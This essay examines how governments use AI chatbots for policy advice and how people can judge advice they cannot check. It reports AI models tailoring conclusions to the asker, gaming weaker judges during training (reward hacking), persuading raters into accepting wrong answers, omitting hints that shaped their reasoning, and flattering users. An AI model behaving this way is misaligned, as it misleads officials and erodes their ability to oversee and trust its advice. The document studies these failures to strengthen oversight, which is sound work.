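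Drafting and summarising are easier to supervise than recommending, because an official can compare a summary with the original, though officials don't always do so. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which errors in AI-written text or citations embarrassed governments after getting into official or semi-official documents.

The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. Wildberger's "two or three more ideas" are recommendations, even if he calls the exercise structuring his thoughts. A summary of twenty reports can steer a minister by leaving out the awkward one, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

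### Governments that may have followed AI advice

There is no documented case of a government following an AI system's recommendation to adopt a policy that surprised the government's own experts, though a few cases come close.

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on most of the world. Outsiders soon worked out that each country's rate was half the US goods trade deficit with it divided by US imports from it, with a minimum of 10 percent. Lesotho, a poor country that sells clothes and diamonds to Americans and buys almost nothing from them, got a tariff of 50 percent. AlgorithmWatch reports that several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was very simplistic and risky.

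AlgorithmWatch says it can't be proved that the administration got its tariff formula from a chatbot. If it did, this would be the clearest case of officials taking a language model's advice. The US trade office published the formula without mentioning AI, and a hurried staff member could have thought of it unaided. The president had wanted high tariffs for decades, so a chatbot could at most have supplied the numbers.

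In the second case, President Trump reportedly spent hours in December 2025 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. A few weeks later Trump ordered the capture, Venezuelan exiles celebrated, and he reportedly came away impressed with Grok. This account comes from a letter by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), who are Trump's opponents and relied on press reports. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation.

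Even if the advice did influence him, it wasn't surprising. Maduro was plainly unpopular, and most people who followed Venezuela would have made the same prediction. The correct prediction is also no evidence that Grok could judge the much harder question of whether capturing Maduro was wise.

The same letter describes a surprising AI error. An intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. A government can therefore come close to acting on a false factual claim, even if it would probably have questioned an equally startling recommendation.

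At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials came closest to handing a decision over to a language model. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had set up to cut spending, had already decided to make cuts and used the model only to find where. They had it pick out contracts that did not directly support patient care, and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The Regulatory Review reports that the list included contracts for critical safety equipment. The programmer later said he would never recommend running his code and doing "what it says".

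We can't tell from these cases how common such influence is, because governments rarely keep or release the prompts. The Democrats argue in their letter that the White House's prompts and the answers it received are presidential records, which it must preserve by law. They also asked for a closed-door briefing on record keeping, contracts with AI companies and security, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026).

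### Answers that change with the reader

Chatbots may rarely surprise officials because they tend to adapt to the person asking. AlgorithmWatch tested this with the kind of background information that government guides tell officials to include in prompts. A model had to answer two emails about regulating AI. One, from the office of the centre-left German politician Saskia Esken, expressed support for strong rules. The other, from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right, expressed concern about the burden on companies. Both asked which position the evidence most strongly supported.

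The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favoured caution, both with medium confidence. The answers differed even though both emails had requested an evidence-based reply that acknowledged uncertainty. An official who sends one email will see only one of the two answers. The tests were small, and in other cases the same kind of change made no difference or the model pointed out that it was being steered.

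In another test, which is directly relevant to surprising advice, the researchers asked the model to score an argument for nuclear power between 0 and 1. The model gave it 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason for the lower score was that such a source was unlikely to hold this view.

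Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had convinced an opponent. Treating such an argument as suspect is defensible if the question is whether the quotation is real, but the unexpected source has no bearing on whether the argument is good. An official who uses a chatbot to sort a pile of reports could easily miss the reports in which an organisation changed its mind.

### Testing policy advice against human documents

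Researchers have begun to test language models on the work of legislators and policy staff. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, collected 15 Romanian law proposals and the official memoranda that justified them. They asked six models for the most likely justification of each proposal, repeating each request five times to produce 450 texts. Another language model then scored each text from 1 to 5 on how close it was to the real memorandum.

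GPT-5-chat, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, while three versions of Meta's Llama averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. These averages somewhat overstate how well the models did. The judge never scored a text below 3 and tended to score longer texts higher, which helped the top three because they wrote much more.

The models did best on laws that carried out European directives or changed procedures, averaging 4.53. They did worst on politically unusual proposals, such as setting aside money for a particular religious institution, which scored 3.93. For these proposals, they gave plausible general reasons that had no basis in the case. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually found the right kinds of argument but was weaker on details, inventing article numbers and getting dates wrong. A busy legislator would probably miss these errors because the argument around them looks competent.

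Official memoranda are an odd standard for judging advice, though, because they can leave out political motives. For example, the memorandum for a grant to one religious institution is unlikely to mention that the sponsors want its members' votes. A model that gave this reason would score lower, even if it was right.

In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice. They matched each human recommendation in 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious harm to children with the evidence behind it. GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 then wrote recommendations from the evidence alone. Specialists with experience of government policymaking rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations on a three-point scale. These scored about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and about 2.5 for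 agreement with the human recommendation, and the specialists considered around 60 percent of them practical enough to act on.

Edwards and colleagues take the gap between the two scores as a sign that the model can offer a different perspective, but it could also mean that the model was vaguer than the people. The 60 percent is hard to interpret because the specialists didn't rate the human recommendations in the same way, and the human recommendations weren't always impressive. In one case, the evidence was that social workers should have looked into a child's wider family, perhaps by drawing a family tree, but the human recommendation was a seven-minute briefing on how to act on gut feelings. A model that suggested drawing family trees would have followed the evidence more closely, even though it would have agreed less with the human recommendation.

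*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a larger test on Chinese and English policy documents, has the same limit. Models have to find clauses, propose solutions and judge whether an action complies with the rules. The researchers wanted to catch what they call false success, an answer that looks reasonable but departs from the policy's intent. That is useful for a clerk who has to apply a policy. It is less useful for someone asking whether the policy is a mistake, because the reference solutions come from the policy itself and answers that challenge it are marked wrong.

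RAND tested the more basic skill of telling what a policy report supports. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) wrote claims about research reports and had AI systems sort them into six categories, which distinguish, for example, unsupported claims from partly inaccurate ones. The systems were right 48 to 54 percent of the time. That is well above the 17 percent or so expected from random guessing, and some of the mistakes must have been between neighbouring categories, but the accuracy is still too low for a minister's briefing.

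Developers have since released much stronger versions of the models tested by Lucau and Voicu and by Edwards and colleagues. RAND's researchers also recommended trying newer reasoning models. Current systems would probably make fewer factual mistakes on all of these tests, but a higher score wouldn't show whether a model's disagreements with people are worth considering.

Imagine 100 yes-or-no policy questions, of which officials get 70 right. Three AI advisors answer the same questions.

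| Advisor | Answers that agree with the officials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the officials | 100 | 70 |
| Disagrees 20 times and is right in 15 of them | 80 | 80 |
| Disagrees 20 times and is right in 5 of them | 80 | 60 |

A test of agreement with officials ranks the model that copies them first and doesn't distinguish between the other two. To tell those two apart, researchers need questions whose answers don't depend on what officials thought, such as questions about the results of policy trials that finished after the models were trained. The studies that compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of real survey experiments did something similar for short messages. Housing programmes and tax reforms are much harder to test this way because few governments run trials of them.

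### How officials respond to algorithmic advice

The usual worry is automation bias, or accepting a machine's answer too easily. AlgorithmWatch quotes a description of two forms this bias takes in policy evaluation. An official may accept an AI finding despite contrary evidence from local experts, or may not look for problems because she assumes the system would have caught them.

Experiments give this worry less support than one might expect. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a teacher's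 group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, but they may have been unusually careful because they took part soon after a national scandal in which the tax authority's use of an algorithm had harmed thousands of families.

Some professionals trust algorithms too little. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave a forecast more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals in the US government gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Pignataro (2026) reports in *Predicting the Future?* that Laura Gilbert, formerly of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, has described how policy experts dismissed her data models. She concludes that experts often rely on confidence instead of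 accuracy, though her account doesn't show whether she or the experts were right.

Officials can also accept an algorithm in principle and then stop following it. In 2011 Kentucky began to require judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges released somewhat more people at first and then gradually returned to their old habits.

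How much weight officials give a machine's advice seems to depend on their experience, recent scandals and sometimes whether the advice fits what they already believe, much as aid agencies preferred models with welcome findings. But these studies used scores and forecasts, often for decisions that officials make repeatedly, and none gave officials a surprising policy recommendation from a language model. A government could run that experiment cheaply by asking officials for their view on a policy, then showing half of them AI advice that agrees with it and the other half equally well-argued AI advice that disagrees.

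### Checking an answer when nobody knows the right one

Most guidance tells officials to keep a human in the loop and check the output. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, turn this into five principles:

- Control: officials choose what the model does, on whose infrastructure, and stay able to do the work without it.
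- Rigour: they treat its output as unverified until they have compared it with original sources and human expertise.
- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which it contributed.
- Fairness: they look for groups and views that it underrepresents, and consult other sources about them.
- Transparency: they disclose its use, in more detail when it affected the substance.

These are sensible, but they suit facts better than recommendations. An official has no original source to check whether 60 is the right limit for ozone. Fourie and colleagues divide policymaking into collecting, interpreting and combining information, and drafting. They don't list choosing between policies separately, although that is when an official most needs to know how far to trust the model.

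AlgorithmWatch complains that someone can technically satisfy most existing rules by skimming a chatbot's answer and approving it. Its own June 2026 guidelines, in Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, are more specific. If a chatbot could influence a decision, the team names one person who is responsible for its use and another who checks. The first person varies the prompts, consults people and sources outside the chatbot, and keeps a short record of which suggestions they accepted, changed or rejected. The second sends the work back if the record doesn't show that the first seriously questioned the chatbot's answers. The team also periodically reviews a sample of its work.

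Their main tool is the swap test, in which an official changes the audience, the stated concern or the source of an argument and checks whether the recommendation changes. In their example, a model asked for the best way to reduce traffic recommends charging drivers, but when asked for a way that limits costs for poorer commuters, it recommends more public transport. The first answer rested on the unstated assumption that "best" meant "most efficient". The test exposes this kind of hidden objective in a minute or two, and it would also have revealed the contradiction between the emails to Esken and Merz.

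A swap test can't show that an answer is true, because a model that is wrong in the same way every time will pass. Asking several colleagues to try their own chatbots doesn't solve this. Helming and Marsh warn that similar answers may come from similar models and prompts, so a team should treat them as a sign of shared influence rather than as agreement between independent advisors.

Officials can do better by splitting a recommendation into smaller questions, some of which people can answer. The ozone limit might be split as follows.

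| Part of the advice | What checking it involves |
|---|---|
| The studies it cites | Finding them and reading what they found |
| The estimate of deaths avoided | Rerunning the calculation with other numbers |
| The assumption that ozone still does harm below 70 | Asking specialists for the best evidence on each side |
| The level of risk the public should accept | Nothing to check; a responsible official has to decide and give reasons |
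| The predicted improvement in health | Comparing it with later results, on a date chosen in advance |

AI can help with the first three. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots check political claims much better when researchers give them curated evidence, so an agency should give its model the relevant studies rather than rely on its training. The third row deserves the most time because if ozone does no harm below 70, there is no case for 60, however good the rest of the answer is.

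Policymakers often ignore the last row, with or without AI. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls policies that four men from the same school wrote overnight in Downing Street. She also describes a £3.7 billion reform in 2014, when Britain's Ministry of Justice handed the supervision of many offenders to 21 private companies without running a pilot first, and paid them by results. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in benefits, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

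A chatbot could have recommended the same reform, and fact-checking in 2014 would not have shown how the reform would turn out. But an official could have asked what signs she would expect to see after six months if the advice was wrong. If she would expect none, she would have had a good reason to try the reform in one region first.

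## Can people judge AI advice they cannot check?

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by AI, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which a computer must decide whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition names three choices and the answer it requires for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three matches. With n choices there are 2ⁿ combinations. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n, like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

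Many computer scientists had believed this hypothesis. Bill Gasarch had said so in a note he wrote about two years before the refutation and published afterward in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons were that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, and that he personally thought there weren't any. He admitted that the failures were not mathematical evidence. Within days of the announcement, his co-blogger Lance Fortnow called the hypothesis "toast" in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but said he had not verified the proof himself. Other researchers posted simpler proofs that same week, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

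Forrester's housing advice, by contrast, is still disputed after more than fifty years. Computer scientists could change their minds quickly because a computer had checked the proof, so they didn't have to trust whoever wrote it. They aren't necessarily more open-minded than housing officials.

### What the computer checked

OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the steps before it. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on whether any reader finds the argument intuitive.

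People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim they want proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. But a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of the easy one.

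An expert can usually spot such slips, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code stated the theorem.

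In the terms used for simulation models, Lean performs verification almost perfectly, but people still have to do the validation. An AI advisor could write a Lean proof that slum clearance makes the simulated city better off under Forrester's equations. The proof would be certain, but it would not show whether cheap housing draws poor people to real cities. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one is often a small job in mathematics, but it is most of the work in justifying a policy.

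A forecast cannot be proved from axioms. If an AI advisor predicts that building 5,000 cheap homes will raise a city's unemployment within ten years, an official can build them and wait, but she cannot observe what unemployment would have been without them. She has to judge the advice before she decides, and she may know less than the advisor. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they have tried to solve it by adding a second AI system or by breaking the question into smaller ones.

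### Two systems argue before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one because the opponent has an incentive to point out its flaws.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some people chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short turns, and then chose again. Others questioned a single AI advisor that had been told to defend one of the statements, whether or not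 it was true.

| What people did | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single advisor | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Read a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Debate helped, though less than the second row suggests. The judges in that row began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of them would probably have improved by guessing again. With about 90 judges, their final score of 57.6 percent isn't reliably better than chance. But another set of people, who read debates before a group discussion, went from 52 to 63 percent, which makes it more likely that the gain is real. The discussion did not raise their score further, so a minister with several advisers could ask them to write down their verdicts before the meeting.

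The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When people who had read debates were at least 85 percent sure, they were right three times out of four, but only about a quarter of their judgments were that confident.

The single advisor did badly partly because the experiment had it argue for the false statement half the time. Such an advisor can hardly improve anyone's accuracy unless people notice when it is wrong. Real AI advisors are right more often than that. But the first row does show that people couldn't tell a good case from a bad one, even when they could ask questions.

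Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but accuracy fell from 72 to 48 percent for Gemma, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be chance. A government that wanted to save time by having a cheaper model judge the debates would need to test that model first.

In earlier experiments from 2022, short debates failed to help people answer difficult reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but much of the advantage disappeared once the judge had the text too. So much of the benefit seems to come from showing the judge evidence they hadn't seen. This is still useful to a minister who hasn't read the studies on ozone.

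The way a side presents its case can also sway judges. In experiments with 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation shifted verdicts by about nine percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

### One system criticises another

An arrangement that needs fewer resources is to have one system answer, a second say whether it agrees and why, and the judge decide. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming and logic problems with five pairs of AI models. In each pair, the stronger model answered and criticised, and the weaker one judged.

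The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. This was mainly because judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added almost nothing.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less of its own checking. Without a critic, the judge in one of these pairs worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts. With one, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent, and in the rest it summarised what the critic had written. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a tired official with two AI memos to compare might well behave the same way.

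People seem to check AI advice less when they have help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. To see how both can happen, suppose an official reviews 100 AI recommendations, of which 80 are sound.

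| | Sound advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice rejected (of 20) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistance | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| With assistance | 76 | 6 | 82 |

Assistance clearly improves the result in the last column, but it also raises the number of bad recommendations the official accepts from 8 to 14. She was better off without it if accepting bad advice means demolishing homes that people need and rejecting good advice means another year of delay.

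Even experts can miss many of an AI system's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses videos of teachers at work. Its developers planted errors in some of the assessments and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. If 100 of 1,000 assessments were wrong, experts with the same success rates would approve 866, of which 56 would be wrong. An assessment they approved would still have about a 6.5 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 percent before the check.

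Confidence can also be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote programs for them, some of which contained defects that caused no visible failure. People were often very confident even when they missed these defects. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In the debate experiment, by contrast, confident judges did better, but they had an opponent pointing out the weak spots.

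Critiques also help only if the person reading them can assess them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist praised a point that all the human reviewers had missed. Another wrote that several critiques seemed reasonable, but admitted to not being an expert in the analysis they criticised. A politician will lack the expertise to judge almost every critique she reads, but she can still use one that points to something an outsider can look up, such as a study that found the opposite.

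### Splitting the task

The ozone recommendation in the previous section could be split into studies, a calculation, an assumption about harm and a choice about risk. Researchers hope people can supervise very difficult work this way, by judging pieces that are each within their ability.

Dividing a task into small pieces works well when every piece has a definite answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that takes 1,048,575 moves. They used each model call for a single move and took repeated votes on each move, and the system finished without a mistake. But the puzzle has fixed rules, and the researchers knew in advance how to divide it.

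Results are more mixed for messier tasks such as summarising books. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. People who had read the books gave the final summaries 6 out of 7 only 5 percent of the time. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. Later models summarise far better, but a detail that seems unimportant in its own passage can still turn out to matter a great deal to the book.

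If a recommendation needs 20 separate claims to be true, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36 percent. A reviewer could reasonably find each claim likely and still approve advice that probably contains an error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the same problem in debates where a false conclusion rested on so many steps that even an honest opponent couldn't find the faulty one. A 2025 proposal by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras has one system break a claim into parts while another estimates how likely each part is. Its mathematical guarantees hold only if small changes in those estimates don't reverse the conclusion.

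That condition is hard to meet for advice like Forrester's, because his surprising results came from the way parts interact. In the New York welfare model, extra help backfired only if overloaded services sent enough families back to welfare. A reviewer who checked each link separately could approve the whole argument without anyone asking how strong the links were, or reject it because no single link looked alarming. Splitting the advice is still worthwhile, but someone has to ask how large the effects are and then recombine the parts, preferably in a small model that others can run.

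### Training on approval

All of these methods treat the AI system as fixed. But developers also use judgments from people or another model to train the system, which makes it more likely to produce whatever the judge approved. If the judge mistakenly approves answers that only look right, the system becomes more likely to produce those too.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a language model on hard mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The researchers had the true answers but did not use them in training. At first the model became more accurate. Later its accuracy fell while the judge approved more of its answers, and the judge became steadily worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

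Training with a critic reduced the problem. The model alternated between solving problems and criticising solutions, and the judge read both before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained directly on the true answers. After the peak, accuracy held up with the critic and declined without it. This difference matters more than the higher peak because, on questions with no answer key, a developer can't see the decline and so won't know when to stop training.

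When critiques had no length limit, the critic came to win almost every case, even though most of the solutions were correct. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, but admitted that this can leave too little room for a subtle objection.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with human judges in 2024. They trained language models on human approval, without asking them to mislead anyone, and then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

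Both studies could measure the damage only because they used questions with known answers. Developers also train models on ratings of essays, plans and advice, where nobody can check the ratings against known answers. An official reading a model's housing recommendation can't tell whether it is convincing because it is right or because training favoured arguments that persuade raters who have only a few minutes to judge them.

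### Reasons that leave out the cause

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal what influenced its advice. Models often fail to mention planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, even when the hints changed their answers. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average, and another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, in 39 percent. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they left out the hint, so length is not a sign of honesty. Rewarding the model for correct answers made its reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

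People aren't reliable on this point either. The world modellers explained at length a wobble that came from a misplaced decimal point. The AI models tested date from 2025 and the hints were artificial, but a politician's question is full of natural hints, including her party, her earlier speeches and the answer her office would like.

How much the omission matters depends on how she uses the reasons. If the model cites a study of ozone and asthma, she can have someone read the study, and it matters little whether the model based its recommendation on the study or found it afterwards. The omission matters much more when she relies on the model's judgment, for instance when it reports that ten studies support one conclusion, five support the opposite, and the ten are better. Then she needs to know whether anything else influenced that judgment. Asking the model won't settle that. A better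 check is to change the suspected influence and ask the question again, as in the swap test.

### Persuasion and flattery

An AI that advises a politician talks to one powerful person many times, so it matters whether it can persuade her and whether it tells her what she wants to hear.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Both methods worked largely by getting the model to produce more facts and evidence, but they also made its claims less accurate. This is a problem for officials, who have learned to respect a memo full of evidence. However, the participants were members of the public, and a minister's staff could check some of the claims before she acted on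 them.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments, people who got flattering replies about a quarrel became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up. They also rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. If users rate flattery highly, training a model on their ratings will tend to make it more flattering. The answers AlgorithmWatch received for Saskia Esken's and Friedrich Merz's offices suggest that something similar can happen with political questions.

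Flattery and persuasion distort surprising advice differently. A flattering advisor withholds advice its user won't like, so a minister may hear too few warnings about her favourite programme and never learn that she missed them. A persuasive advisor makes the surprising advice she does receive look better supported than it is. Flattery is probably the more common danger for a politician, because ordinary use encourages it and nobody complains. A second system told to make the strongest case against her plan would help counter flattery, since it has to disagree with her whatever she prefers, but it would not make the arguments on either side more accurate.

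### Policy questions have no answer key

Nearly all of these experiments use questions whose answers are already known. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 because people held strong and opposing beliefs about the subject. These claims are closer to politics than mathematics problems are, but the experiment also required claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, so one side in each debate had the published evidence behind it. In a debate about whether cheap housing raises unemployment, both debaters would have some evidence and neither would know the answer.

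It is also harder to confirm that a critic will help with policy advice. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They could measure this by running programs and comparing solutions to logic puzzles. To measure it for housing advice, a ministry would need a large set of housing recommendations with known results, which would also make a critic much less necessary.

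Building such a record takes a long time. If an AI advisor gets 70 percent of yes-or-no policy forecasts right, it would take about 47 forecasts with known outcomes to show, by the usual statistical standards, that it does better than a coin flip. A ministry that gets five such forecasts a year and waits two years for each outcome would need more than eleven years, and by then the developer will have replaced the model many times. Short-term forecasts, such as how many families will apply for a voucher in the first month, would build a record much faster, but they test a different skill from predicting how the vouchers will affect employment.

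Some disagreements have no correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied debates on subjective questions, where a judge's accuracy cannot be computed, and found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior views. So if a minister asks for a debate on whether a city should count the welfare of people who might move in, the model may argue better for the side it already favours. The debate could still be useful, because it would make explicit an objective that Forrester's model left implicit. She would have to ignore who won and use the debate to find out what she is choosing between.

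People can judge some aspects of policy advice without knowing the right answer. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three reviewers, all economists or quantitative social scientists, assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted research that had no answer key. They asked whether the study was feasible, whether its design could separate cause from coincidence, and whether its results were consistent with one another. Their agreement averaged 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also counted it as a success when the person in charge noticed a flawed design and refused to publish. A ministry could ask the same questions about an AI advisor's evidence. For example, a comparison of two cities that already differed before the policy began is weak evidence, whoever proposes it. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, since they may have the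 same training and miss the same problems.

Governments could also test these methods on policy, using finished randomised trials whose results are not yet published. Officials would read a short description of each programme, predict whether it worked, read a debate or a single critique, and predict again. Predicting failure every time could be hard to beat. It would have been right for 75 percent of the twelve American job-retention programmes, of which three clearly worked.

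## How much should surprise count against advice?

When researchers test social programmes carefully, most turn out to do little good. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about programme evaluation, reports on 90 education programmes that the US Institute of Education Sciences tested in randomised trials. Close to 90 percent had weak or no positive effects. In trials of job programmes for the Department of Labor, the share was about 75 percent. Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* cites a review of ten large federal programmes, nine of which had weak or no positive effects.

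A policy usually has a low chance of helping before anyone recommends it. Suppose 10 percent of the policies an official might try would help, and an AI advisor recommends 80 percent of the helpful ones and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 policies, it recommends 80 of the 100 that would help and 180 of the 900 that wouldn't. Only 80 of its 260 recommendations, or about 31 percent, would help. The advisor judges four out of five policies correctly, but most of its recommendations are wrong because unhelpful policies are much more common.

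The calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of helpful policies recommended ÷ share of unhelpful policies recommended)

The old odds are 1 to 9. The recommendation multiplies them by 80/20, or 4, which gives 4 to 9.

The people who ran those disappointing programmes presumably expected them to work, so the 10 percent doesn't include a penalty for surprise. Advice is surprising when informed people expected the opposite, and their opinion is also evidence. Suppose they oppose 80 percent of unhelpful policies and 20 percent of helpful ones, and make their mistakes independently of the advisor. Their opposition then divides the odds by 4, which cancels the effect of the recommendation and returns the chance to 10 percent. If they instead oppose 60 percent of unhelpful policies and 50 percent of helpful ones, their opposition lowers the chance only to about 27 percent.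 Surprise should therefore count more against advice when informed people have judged similar questions accurately in the past.

### When two advisors agree

An official who doubts a recommendation may ask a second advisor. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again. Both advisors recommend 64 of the 100 helpful policies and 36 of the 900 others, so the chance that the policy helps rises from 31 to 64 percent. But if the second advisor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it recommends the same 260 policies and the chance stays at 31 percent.

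Real advisors fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two AI models accepting the same false claim. Applied to policies, the probability that both advisors recommend an unhelpful one is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each recommends unhelpful policies, and r is the correlation between their mistakes. With both rates at 20 percent, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16r. The table assumes that their mistakes about helpful policies are equally correlated.

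| Correlation between mistakes | Helpful policies both recommend (of 100) | Unhelpful policies both recommend (of 900) | Chance that a policy both recommend helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 67 | 65 | 51% |
| 0.39 | 70 | 92 | 43% |
| 0.77 | 76 | 147 | 34% |
| 1 | 80 | 180 | 31% |

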